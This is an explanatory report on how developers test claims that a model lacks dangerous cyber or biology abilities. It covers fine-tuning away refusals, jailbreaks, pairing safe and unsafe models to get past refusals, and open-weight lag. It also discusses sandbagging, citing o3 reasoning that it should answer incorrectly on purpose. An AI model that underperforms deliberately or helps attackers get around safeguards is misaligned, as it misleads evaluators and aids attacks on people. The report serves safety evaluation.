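Small token budgets don't explain every low score. All ten models in McFadyen and colleagues' capture-the-flag data were still improving at 50 million tokens, but on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000. Extra tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. Even in security work, they don't always help. On the defensive benchmark in *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than some of the other models.

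If the transcripts contain refusals, the developer needs a version of Heron trained not to refuse. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI made such a version of it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the ordinary model scored zero on a set of free-response questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and trained it further on biology and web browsing, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

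Their results for hacking were different. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so they had no refusals to remove. Training it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges raised its score on professional-level ones only slightly, within the margin of error. None of the other methods they tried added more than four points. Most of the failures they saw came from poor general agent skills, such as managing time when commands ran slowly, and the model's earlier training was already meant to improve those skills.

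Borrowing the rival's agent software takes more engineering and is possible only if the rival's developer has published it. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on the same general-assistant questions with three kinds of agent software. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best software than with the worst, or 14 points higher if attempts spoiled by a technical defect count as failures. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points. One of the three programs also had different tools, so the differences may not be due only to how the software organised the work.

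The best choice of software depended on who made the model. Dividing the work between a planner, an actor and a rater beat a simple loop for Anthropic's models, but not for Google's or OpenAI's. If Heron improves a lot in Kestrel's software, Heron's developer's elicitation was weak. If it doesn't improve, the software may suit Kestrel better, so Heron's developer should also try to improve its own software.

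Finding out why a model scored lower can be cheap. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports results for an open-weight Qwen model on capture-the-flag tasks for high-school students. Simple methods, such as having the model rewrite its prompt after each failure, improved its performance by more than 40% for under $36 of computing.

Fine-tuning on the task itself comes last because it needs access to the model's parameters and worked examples, though perhaps not many. In the same study, the Qwen model got better at unseen tasks after training on just 33 of its own successful runs. If an attacker could do the same to Heron, the fact that Kestrel had special training and Heron didn't would offer little reassurance.

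If a few dozen examples take Heron past the threshold, it probably had most of the ability already. If it improves slowly over thousands of examples, it is more likely learning something new. No improvement is harder to interpret because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, a model may be unable to copy the solutions it is shown but able to succeed with a strategy that the evaluators never thought of.

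### When the model really does lack the ability

Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much they know about one dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed this by training models from scratch with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents likely to teach biology relevant to weapons.

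Their filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of technical terms. For the main stage of training, they dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. For the final stage of 50 billion tokens, they did the same for one model, but for another they used a small classifier to identify the harmless flagged documents and kept those.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the public version, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the options. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge and reasoning showed no decline.

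O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology text. The training ran for 10,000 steps and took 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps.

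The filtered and unfiltered models had similar general scores, so someone comparing only those scores might have wrongly concluded that the filtered model was hiding its knowledge of biology. Careful filtering can therefore explain why a developer's model scores lower than a rival's in biology, and slow recovery under fine-tuning is good evidence for that explanation.

Filtering protects much less when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions the researchers prepared when each prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore help with things it never learned, although the researchers note that an attacker with the same tool could look them up directly. Another safeguard made the models worse at using information in the prompt, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with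 supplied information.

They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, so getting good training data may be the harder part. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. These were also small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the effect may differ in a large model that works as an agent.

Merely reducing the biology data a model is trained on may do little to lower its biology scores. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general scores and no such reduction, after training both models not to refuse. The two models did about equally well on biology.

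Filtering probably doesn't explain Heron's low score, because exploiting software relies heavily on ordinary programming knowledge, which Heron's developer is unlikely to have filtered out.

### Why a shortfall can't prove sandbagging

A sandbagging model would probably keep up with its rivals on ordinary programming and fall behind on tasks that look like tests of dangerous ability. For example, Heron might repair a memory bug when a user asks but fail to exploit the same bug in the cyber test. It might also fail easy exploits while solving harder ones.

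Causes other than sandbagging can produce much the same pattern. Refusals and filtered training data also lower scores mainly on dangerous subjects, and a model may be better at repairing bugs than exploiting them because the skills differ. A sharp rise in score after fine-tuning is consistent with sandbagging, but the model may instead have lacked practice with the test's tools. A low score alone can't establish that a model was sandbagging.

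Transcripts can sometimes show that a model scored low on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and reasoned that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". A similar passage in Heron's transcripts would be direct evidence that it underperformed deliberately. Finding none is only weak evidence that it didn't, because a model may not write down its reasons.

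The pattern of wrong answers might also reveal sandbagging. Someone who guesses on four-option questions will get about 25% right, so psychologists who test for faked impairment take a much lower score as a sign that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the method could easily miss their sandbagging. Heron's exploitation tasks aren't multiple-choice, so the method doesn't apply to them.

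Hidden underperformance doesn't require a scheming model either. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), developers could cause it accidentally by suppressing dangerous knowledge they meant to remove. Training against refusals could also cause it, if only open refusals are penalised and the model learns to do badly without saying so. A version of Heron that has stopped refusing may therefore still perform below its full ability. Whether the underperformance is strategic or accidental hardly matters for the inability claim, since an attacker may be able to bring the ability out in both cases.

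Comparisons between models would miss sandbagging entirely if all the comparators did it too.

### The retest

Suppose Kestrel's developer publishes its agent software. Heron's developer uses that software to run a version of Heron trained not to refuse, with 50 million tokens per task. This version solves 17 tasks, which is still well short of 25.

The developer estimates that a retest like this would fail 30% of the time even if Heron had the latent capability, and 95% of the time if it didn't. (The remaining 5% allows for a false pass, perhaps because Heron found a solution online.) A doubt of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3, so:

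new odds = 1/3 × 0.30/0.95 = 0.105

That is a 9.5% probability that the claim is false, close to the roughly 10% before Kestrel's release. Kestrel's pass had tripled the odds, and the failed retest divided them by 3.2.

The retest was still informative. If Kestrel had never come out, the same failure would have cut the doubt from 10% to about 3%. But here it only offset Kestrel's result, so the developer can't cite the retest as a reason to be more confident than it was at release.

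If Heron had reached the threshold in the retest, the doubt would have jumped to 82%. The developer could then have checked the transcripts for leaked solutions and, if it found none, would have had to withdraw the claim.

The 30% figure is the most open to dispute. If Kestrel's software suits Heron badly, the chance of missing a real ability might be 60%, and the doubt would fall only to 17%. That chance would also be higher if Heron had scored 24 rather than 17, because a smaller improvement would take it past the threshold.

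Heron's developer could estimate the figure by planting an ability and checking whether the retest finds it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used "password-locked" models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The developer could train a copy of Heron to solve the tasks, lock the ability behind a password, and count how often the retest uncovers it without the password. That would measure how well the retest finds suppressed abilities, though perhaps not how well it finds abilities that need better tools.

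Calculations like this can look more precise than they are. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that formally weighing some of the evidence forced the reviewers to examine it from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". Heron's developer should record why it chose 30%, so that an auditor can challenge the reasoning as well as the number.

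Repeating the retest would do little to lower the doubt further. If Heron failed because the software doesn't suit it, it will probably fail again for the same reason. Fine-tuning is more useful because it can reveal abilities that software and larger budgets miss. Suppose fine-tuning would still miss 40% of the abilities that the retest missed, and that a model without the ability would again fail 95% of the time. If Heron also failed after fine-tuning, the doubt would drop to about 4%, and the developer would be more confident in the claim than it was at release.

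## Measuring what rival and open-weight models already make possible

The retest helps settle whether Heron could assist with a cyberattack. How much its help would matter depends on what the attacker in the risk model, a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks, can already get from other models.

Kestrel's 32 solved tasks show only that the ability exists. If Kestrel's developer keeps the model in-house or shares it only with approved partners, the analyst can't use that ability. If the developer sells access to the public, the analyst can use whatever the safeguards allow. If anyone can download Kestrel's parameters, the analyst can use the full ability, given the money and skill to run the model.

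### From existing ability to available ability

In spring 2026, most attackers couldn't use Claude Mythos Preview's abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that the company gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anyone who took Mythos's scores as a measure of the help criminals already had would have been months too early.

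Access can also be partial. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Chinese company Z.ai restricted access to its open-weight model GLM-5.3 only temporarily. It published the model's cyber scores, spent two weeks on safety tests with vetted security partners, and then let everyone download the model.

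How much an attacker can get from a closed model on public sale depends on its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused cyberattack tasks so consistently that the nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. It also reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can patch its model once it learns of a jailbreak, so what an attacker can get from a closed model can change from week to week, and an auditor should note the date of any test.

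An open-weight model's safeguards are much weaker protection, because its users can remove them. Often users can get past the safeguards without removing them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short cyber tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. That is more than the analyst's whole budget, but somebody else can pay it once and upload the modified model. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

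The analyst also has to pay to run the model. One attempt at AISI's simulated networks, with 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $1,000, the analyst could make about 21 attempts with GLM-5.2 or more than 800 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone who wants to run a model at home, where no provider can monitor its use, has to wait longer for the same capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year.

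Heron's developer can measure this by running its own 50 tasks on whatever the analyst could use. Suppose an open-weight model called Plover solves 20 of them with its refusals trained away. Kestrel's public version refuses most of the tasks and solves 12, including four that Plover missed. An attacker with both models can then solve 24 tasks, fewer than the 32 that Kestrel solved for its own developer. That is one short of the threshold of 25, but the attacker might solve more by splitting a single task between the two models or disguising a request as several harmless ones.

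A more direct method is to have an available model attempt a realistic attack within the attacker's budget. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) did this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes the code for its security fixes before the fixes reach users. GLM-5.3 used that code to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Just loading a malicious page could let an attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords. The price matches the analyst's budget, but AI researchers set up these experiments, so showing that an analyst could do the same would require a trial with analysts.

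### Able, or merely willing

Tests of open-weight models measure both what a model can do and which requests it complies with, and the two kinds of result are easy to confuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports them in separate chapters and uses different set-ups for each.

For the ability tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and had the system-level safeguards (the filters around a model) switched off for the closed American models. It left the refusals trained into every model in place. The scores below are percentages.

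| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |

For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the publicly available versions of the closed models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. It refused none of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose, so an attacker could get this kind of help without a jailbreak by leaving out the motive.

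According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. That seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks were phrased more like CAISI's exploit-building tasks, but the discrepancy is also a reason not to treat a refusal rate as a fixed property of a model.

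In the biology part of CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but did not check whether they were correct. A model that gave long, confident, wrong instructions would therefore look unsafe on this test, even though its answers would be of little use to anyone. The result is evidence that GLM-5.2 has weak safeguards, but it doesn't show how much biology the model knows.

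Tests of newer open-weight models show ability rising quickly while safeguards stay weak. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. The next July, its successor Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American test, and NIST reports that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. (GLM-5.2's score was 21% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points between reports mean little.)

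GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to Vonk's account of Anthropic's tests, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (13.7%). Even if every attempt were independent, the 1.5-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so this result can't establish which model is better. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

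Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic chose the techniques and sells a competing product, so the comparison calls for some caution. The GLM-5.3 result also matters less than it seems to, because anyone determined can download the model and remove the safeguards.

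Irregular's results are more modest. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. A model can evidently come close to Mythos at exploiting a known bug but be less impressive at completing a whole attack.

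### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer whose closed rival has just shown a dangerous ability will want to know how soon anyone will be able to download it. Researchers usually answer with a lag in months. They take an open-weight model's score, find when closed models first reached that score, and count forward:

lag = date of the comparison − date when closed models first reached the same score

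An open-weight model's lag can be counted up to the day it came out or up to the day of the calculation, and the choice changes the result. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October 2026, reports Epoch AI's estimate. According to *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Counting from those two releases to mid-October gives six to seven months, while counting to GLM-5.3's own release in August gives four to five.

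The longer figure describes what attackers could download in October, while the shorter one is better for guessing how long a new closed model's ability will take to reach them. The lag measured to the present day grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops.

On general benchmarks, the lag looks shorter. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each leading open-weight model to the earliest closed model with the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. By that measure, the lag peaked at almost 10 months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026.

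Epoch AI found a similar lag on its own general index, reporting in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. It found a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, so the subject of the test matters. But Epoch AI's general and cyber figures also describe different models on different dates, so the subject may not explain the whole difference between them.

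GLM-5.2 is a better illustration, because several organisations measured the same model. It came out on 16 June 2026.

| Measure | Closed model at about the same level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (general) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber index | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
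| CAISI's general index | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

According to CAISI's figures, GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in cyber. Epoch AI's figures, four months behind in general ability and six to seven in cyber, would lead one to expect the opposite.

CAISI's indexes come from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

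ln(p / (1 − p)) = θᵢ − δⱼ

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Because the method accounts for each task's difficulty, it can compare models that haven't all taken the same tasks. On its charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points below it solves it one time in eleven.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement about general ability. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, a public test, but scored 19 points lower on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. An auditor who wants to know what attackers can do against unfamiliar targets should give more weight to the private tests, which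 developers can't easily train on.

AISI's two rows suggest that task length matters too. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on short tasks and for the first 11 steps of a simulated attack, then stalled. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

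A lag measured in months can stay the same while the gap in ability grows. In October the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. If closed models improve faster, the same six-month lag will amount to more points. Past lags also don't reliably predict future ones. In July AISI warned that the lag it had found, four to seven months, didn't predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A few weeks later, GLM-5.3 very nearly reproduced Mythos's results on ExploitBench.

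None of these organisations gives a comparable figure for biology. Epoch AI's estimates cover cyber, spatial reasoning and general ability, CAISI tested willingness rather than knowledge, and AISI says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other fields. SaferAI comes closest. It found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but this doesn't give a number of months for biology alone. A developer claiming that its model lacks a biological capability should test the current open-weight models itself rather than use the cyber figure.

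### How OpenAI estimated the worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, is the most detailed published example of such a comparison. OpenAI wouldn't be able to undo the release, so Wallace and colleagues first tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build a model of this class from scratch.

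They started from a nearly finished copy of the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, and continued its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They trained away its refusals and gave it practice in biology and web browsing. In early experiments it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For the hacking challenges, they gave it a command line and a browser, and blocked every website they could find that contained solutions.

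In biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models that were already available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without giving these any extra training. To estimate what a browser would add, they used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek's R1. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, which they took as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from OpenAI's public model by tricking it.

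| Biology test | Adapted gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that papers leave out | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Free-response questions on biological threats | Worse | Too close to all three to separate |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
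| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

The adapted model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. Letting many copies answer and taking the most popular answer didn't help.

The hacking tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, and no version of gpt-oss beat it. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

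OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports two conclusions drawn from these results. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that attackers could not train gpt-oss up to the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cyber. OpenAI also thought the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This second conclusion is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Wallace and colleagues write that both gpt-oss's absolute ability and this comparison supported the release.

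Performing no better than o3 doesn't establish that the adapted gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but it treated ChatGPT agent as High even though the two had scored about the same. The adapted gpt-oss was therefore close to a threshold that OpenAI couldn't place exactly.

The comparison with other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss training that the other models never got, so they probably overstated its lead. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking also came out too late for SecureBio's tests. The study didn't compare gpt-oss with any other open-weight model on hacking, so it couldn't measure how much gpt-oss added to the hacking ability that people could already download.

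It couldn't establish a worst case either. The training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the agent software was simple. OpenAI had filtered dangerous material out of the original training data, and the researchers didn't try putting it back. Most of the tests were proxy tasks, so even a perfect score would leave some doubt about whether the model could do the real ones.

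Later releases have overtaken the 2025 baseline, most obviously in hacking. gpt-oss scored zero on simple simulated networks, but within a year Kimi K3 had finished a 32-step attack, and soon afterwards GLM-5.3 was building browser exploits. The change is harder to measure in biology, but a model a few months behind GPT-5.5 is probably well ahead of o3, the ceiling in OpenAI's study.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models up to High or beyond. A company that repeated their study today would have to include GLM-5.3 in its baseline. If its new model only matched GLM-5.3, the company could report, as OpenAI did, that the release barely improves on what people can already download. But that comparison wouldn't show whether attackers could train the model up to High in cyber, and the answer to that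 question might well have changed since the original study.

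## When dangerous ability elsewhere makes an inability claim worth less

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models addressed marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds, rather than absolute risk, which is the total. If attackers would succeed in 4% of attempts without a new model and 5% with it, the model's marginal risk is one percentage point and the absolute risk is 5%.

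*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing how much open-weight models add to deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete.

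Marginal risk can differ a lot from one harm to another. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from people using open image models to make sexual images of others without consent, because non-experts can use these models easily and developers can't withdraw them after release. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too.

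That second judgement was made in February 2024, on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By August 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to build Firefox exploits. A finding of low marginal risk therefore needs a date, as a test score does.

### The case for counting only what a model adds

Marginal risk is most useful to a developer deciding whether to build a safeguard. Suppose Heron can write exploits after all, and so can Kestrel, which anyone can use. Heron's developer could spend months building filters, but an attacker blocked by them could switch to Kestrel. The filters would mostly inconvenience honest security researchers, and the developer might have done more good by helping power companies fix their software.

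In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Niels Provos (2026) takes this view of cyberattacks in general. Restricting a model only works if access to it is scarce and controllable, and Provos argues that hacking ability has already spread too far for that. Provos prefers defences that work whichever model the attacker used, such as blocking outgoing connections by default so that an intruder can't download more tools.

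Some developers have given similar reasons. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 policy that if another company passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, relaxing Anthropic's own safeguards would add little risk. OpenAI wrote that another company's release of such a model would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the risk.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3. The framework proposes matching a developer's precautions to how its model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would get a simplified evaluation.

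The best closed model is the wrong baseline if attackers can't use it. An open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview in spring 2026 would have counted as only level with the frontier, but it would have given criminals abilities they had never had. Tse and colleagues use a better test elsewhere in the same document, calling the added risk minimal if a model copies abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

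### Two baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two baselines that developers tend to mix up. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI models, or with only those available at a fixed past date, such as 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline applied.

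Kestrel's release reduces Heron's marginal risk if the baseline is post-AI, because the attacker in that comparison now has Kestrel. If the baseline is pre-AI, the release doesn't change Heron's marginal risk.

Researchers can measure marginal effects directly by giving one group a model and another only the internet. Provos cites a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory biology. Of those with access to leading models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that is a difference of one person, so the trial found no sign that the models helped novices finish, though the group with models did get further on some intermediate steps. Because the control group had only the internet, this is a pre-AI comparison. A post-AI comparison for a new model would need a control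 group using the best model already available, and the result could easily be different.

### What Kestrel does to Heron's numbers

No such trial exists for Heron, so the figures here are invented. The data analyst in the risk model succeeds in 1% of attack attempts without a capable model and 5% with one. Heron's developer relied on its inability claim and gave the model no special cyber safeguards. If the claim is false and no other capable model is available, Heron raises the analyst's success rate by 4 percentage points.

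Now suppose Kestrel is on sale and helps with attacks when asked, and that 70% of attackers would find and use it. Heron makes a difference only to the other 30%, so a false claim adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points.

Meanwhile, Kestrel's result has raised the doubt about the claim from 10% to 25%. (This is the doubt before any retest.) Multiplying the doubt by what a false claim would add gives the developer's expected addition to the risk:

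before: 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 points

after: 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 points

Attackers have a 1% chance of success without help. Before Kestrel, the overall chance was 1 + 0.4 = 1.4%. Afterwards, Kestrel adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points and Heron adds an expected 0.3, bringing the total to 4.1%.

| | Before Kestrel | With Kestrel on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the claim | 10% | 25% |
| What a false claim adds | 4 points | 1.2 points |
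| Heron's expected addition | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.4% | 4.1% |

These figures suit different decisions. The developer can use the doubt about its claim to decide whether to retest Heron and whether it can still sign the claim. If the claim is false, perfect safeguards on Heron could lower the attack success rate by at most 1.2 points. While the developer doesn't know whether the claim is false, it should weigh the cost of those safeguards against the expected addition of 0.3 points. A power company deciding how much to spend on defence needs the 4.1%, because it doesn't matter to the company which model the attacker used. It should now expect 41 of every 1,000 attempts to succeed, up from 14.

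The claim has become much less credible and attacks have become about three times as likely to succeed, even though the expected addition has fallen by a quarter. Someone who looked only at the expected addition would conclude that the situation had improved slightly.

The fall also depends on the 70%. For the expected addition to go down, the share of attackers who switch to Kestrel has to exceed

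1 − (old doubt / new doubt) = 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 60%

If only half of the attackers would switch to Kestrel, a false claim adds 2 points and the expected addition rises to 0.5. To argue that Kestrel has made Heron less of a worry, a developer therefore needs evidence that most attackers would use Kestrel.

If Kestrel's developer later withdraws it, a false claim about Heron again adds 4 points. The doubt is still 25%, so the expected addition is 1 point, two and a half times what it was at Heron's release. A retest can avoid this. After the failed retest and the failed fine-tuning described earlier, the doubt was about 4%, so Heron's expected addition would be 0.16 points even with Kestrel gone. An open-weight Kestrel couldn't be withdrawn, so a developer can rely on an open-weight baseline for longer than on a closed one.

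### Would attackers really switch?

Williams and colleagues give three conditions that must hold for a company to lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing misuse. Attackers must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The first two conditions determine the 70%. If 80% of attackers know what Kestrel can do and seven in eight of those would switch, the result is 0.8 × 0.875 = 70%.

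Williams and colleagues question whether attackers would be aware of the more dangerous model. An attacker may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one, so if Heron is well known and Kestrel isn't, Heron's safeguards prevent more harm than a comparison of the models' abilities suggests. Attackers' awareness can change quickly, though, for instance when newspapers report Kestrel's score.

They expect switching to be easy in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one may require computing hardware and some skill in setting it up. Attackers needn't remove the model's safeguards themselves, since they can download a copy that somebody else has already modified.

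If Heron's developer bans accounts for attempted attacks, it can compare the number of bans before and after Kestrel's release. A sharp fall would suggest that attackers had switched to Kestrel, though they might instead have become better at hiding.

Williams and colleagues think the condition that attackers gain nothing from combining models is unlikely to hold. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired capable models that refuse malicious requests with weaker models that don't. An attacker gives the capable model the hard but benign part of the task and the weaker model the easy but malicious part.

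In one test, models had to write working programs that contained a deliberate security hole. The test had 300 cases, from 100 programming exercises with three possible flaws each. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused. Meta's Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2% of cases with a single prompt and 3% in two stages. Together the two models succeeded in 43%. Pairing with Opus helped less for some weak models that were already better at the task. Mistral 7B rose from 24% to 50%, and Mixtral 8x7B from 25% to 31%.

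The percentages don't show what current models can do, because GPT-4 graded the answers, Claude 3 Opus helped write the exercises, and all these models are long out of date. But the capable model never produced anything malicious, so a developer testing it alone would have found nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a well-behaved model could add a large marginal risk, and that developers should keep testing combinations of models after release because any new model could create a new risk.

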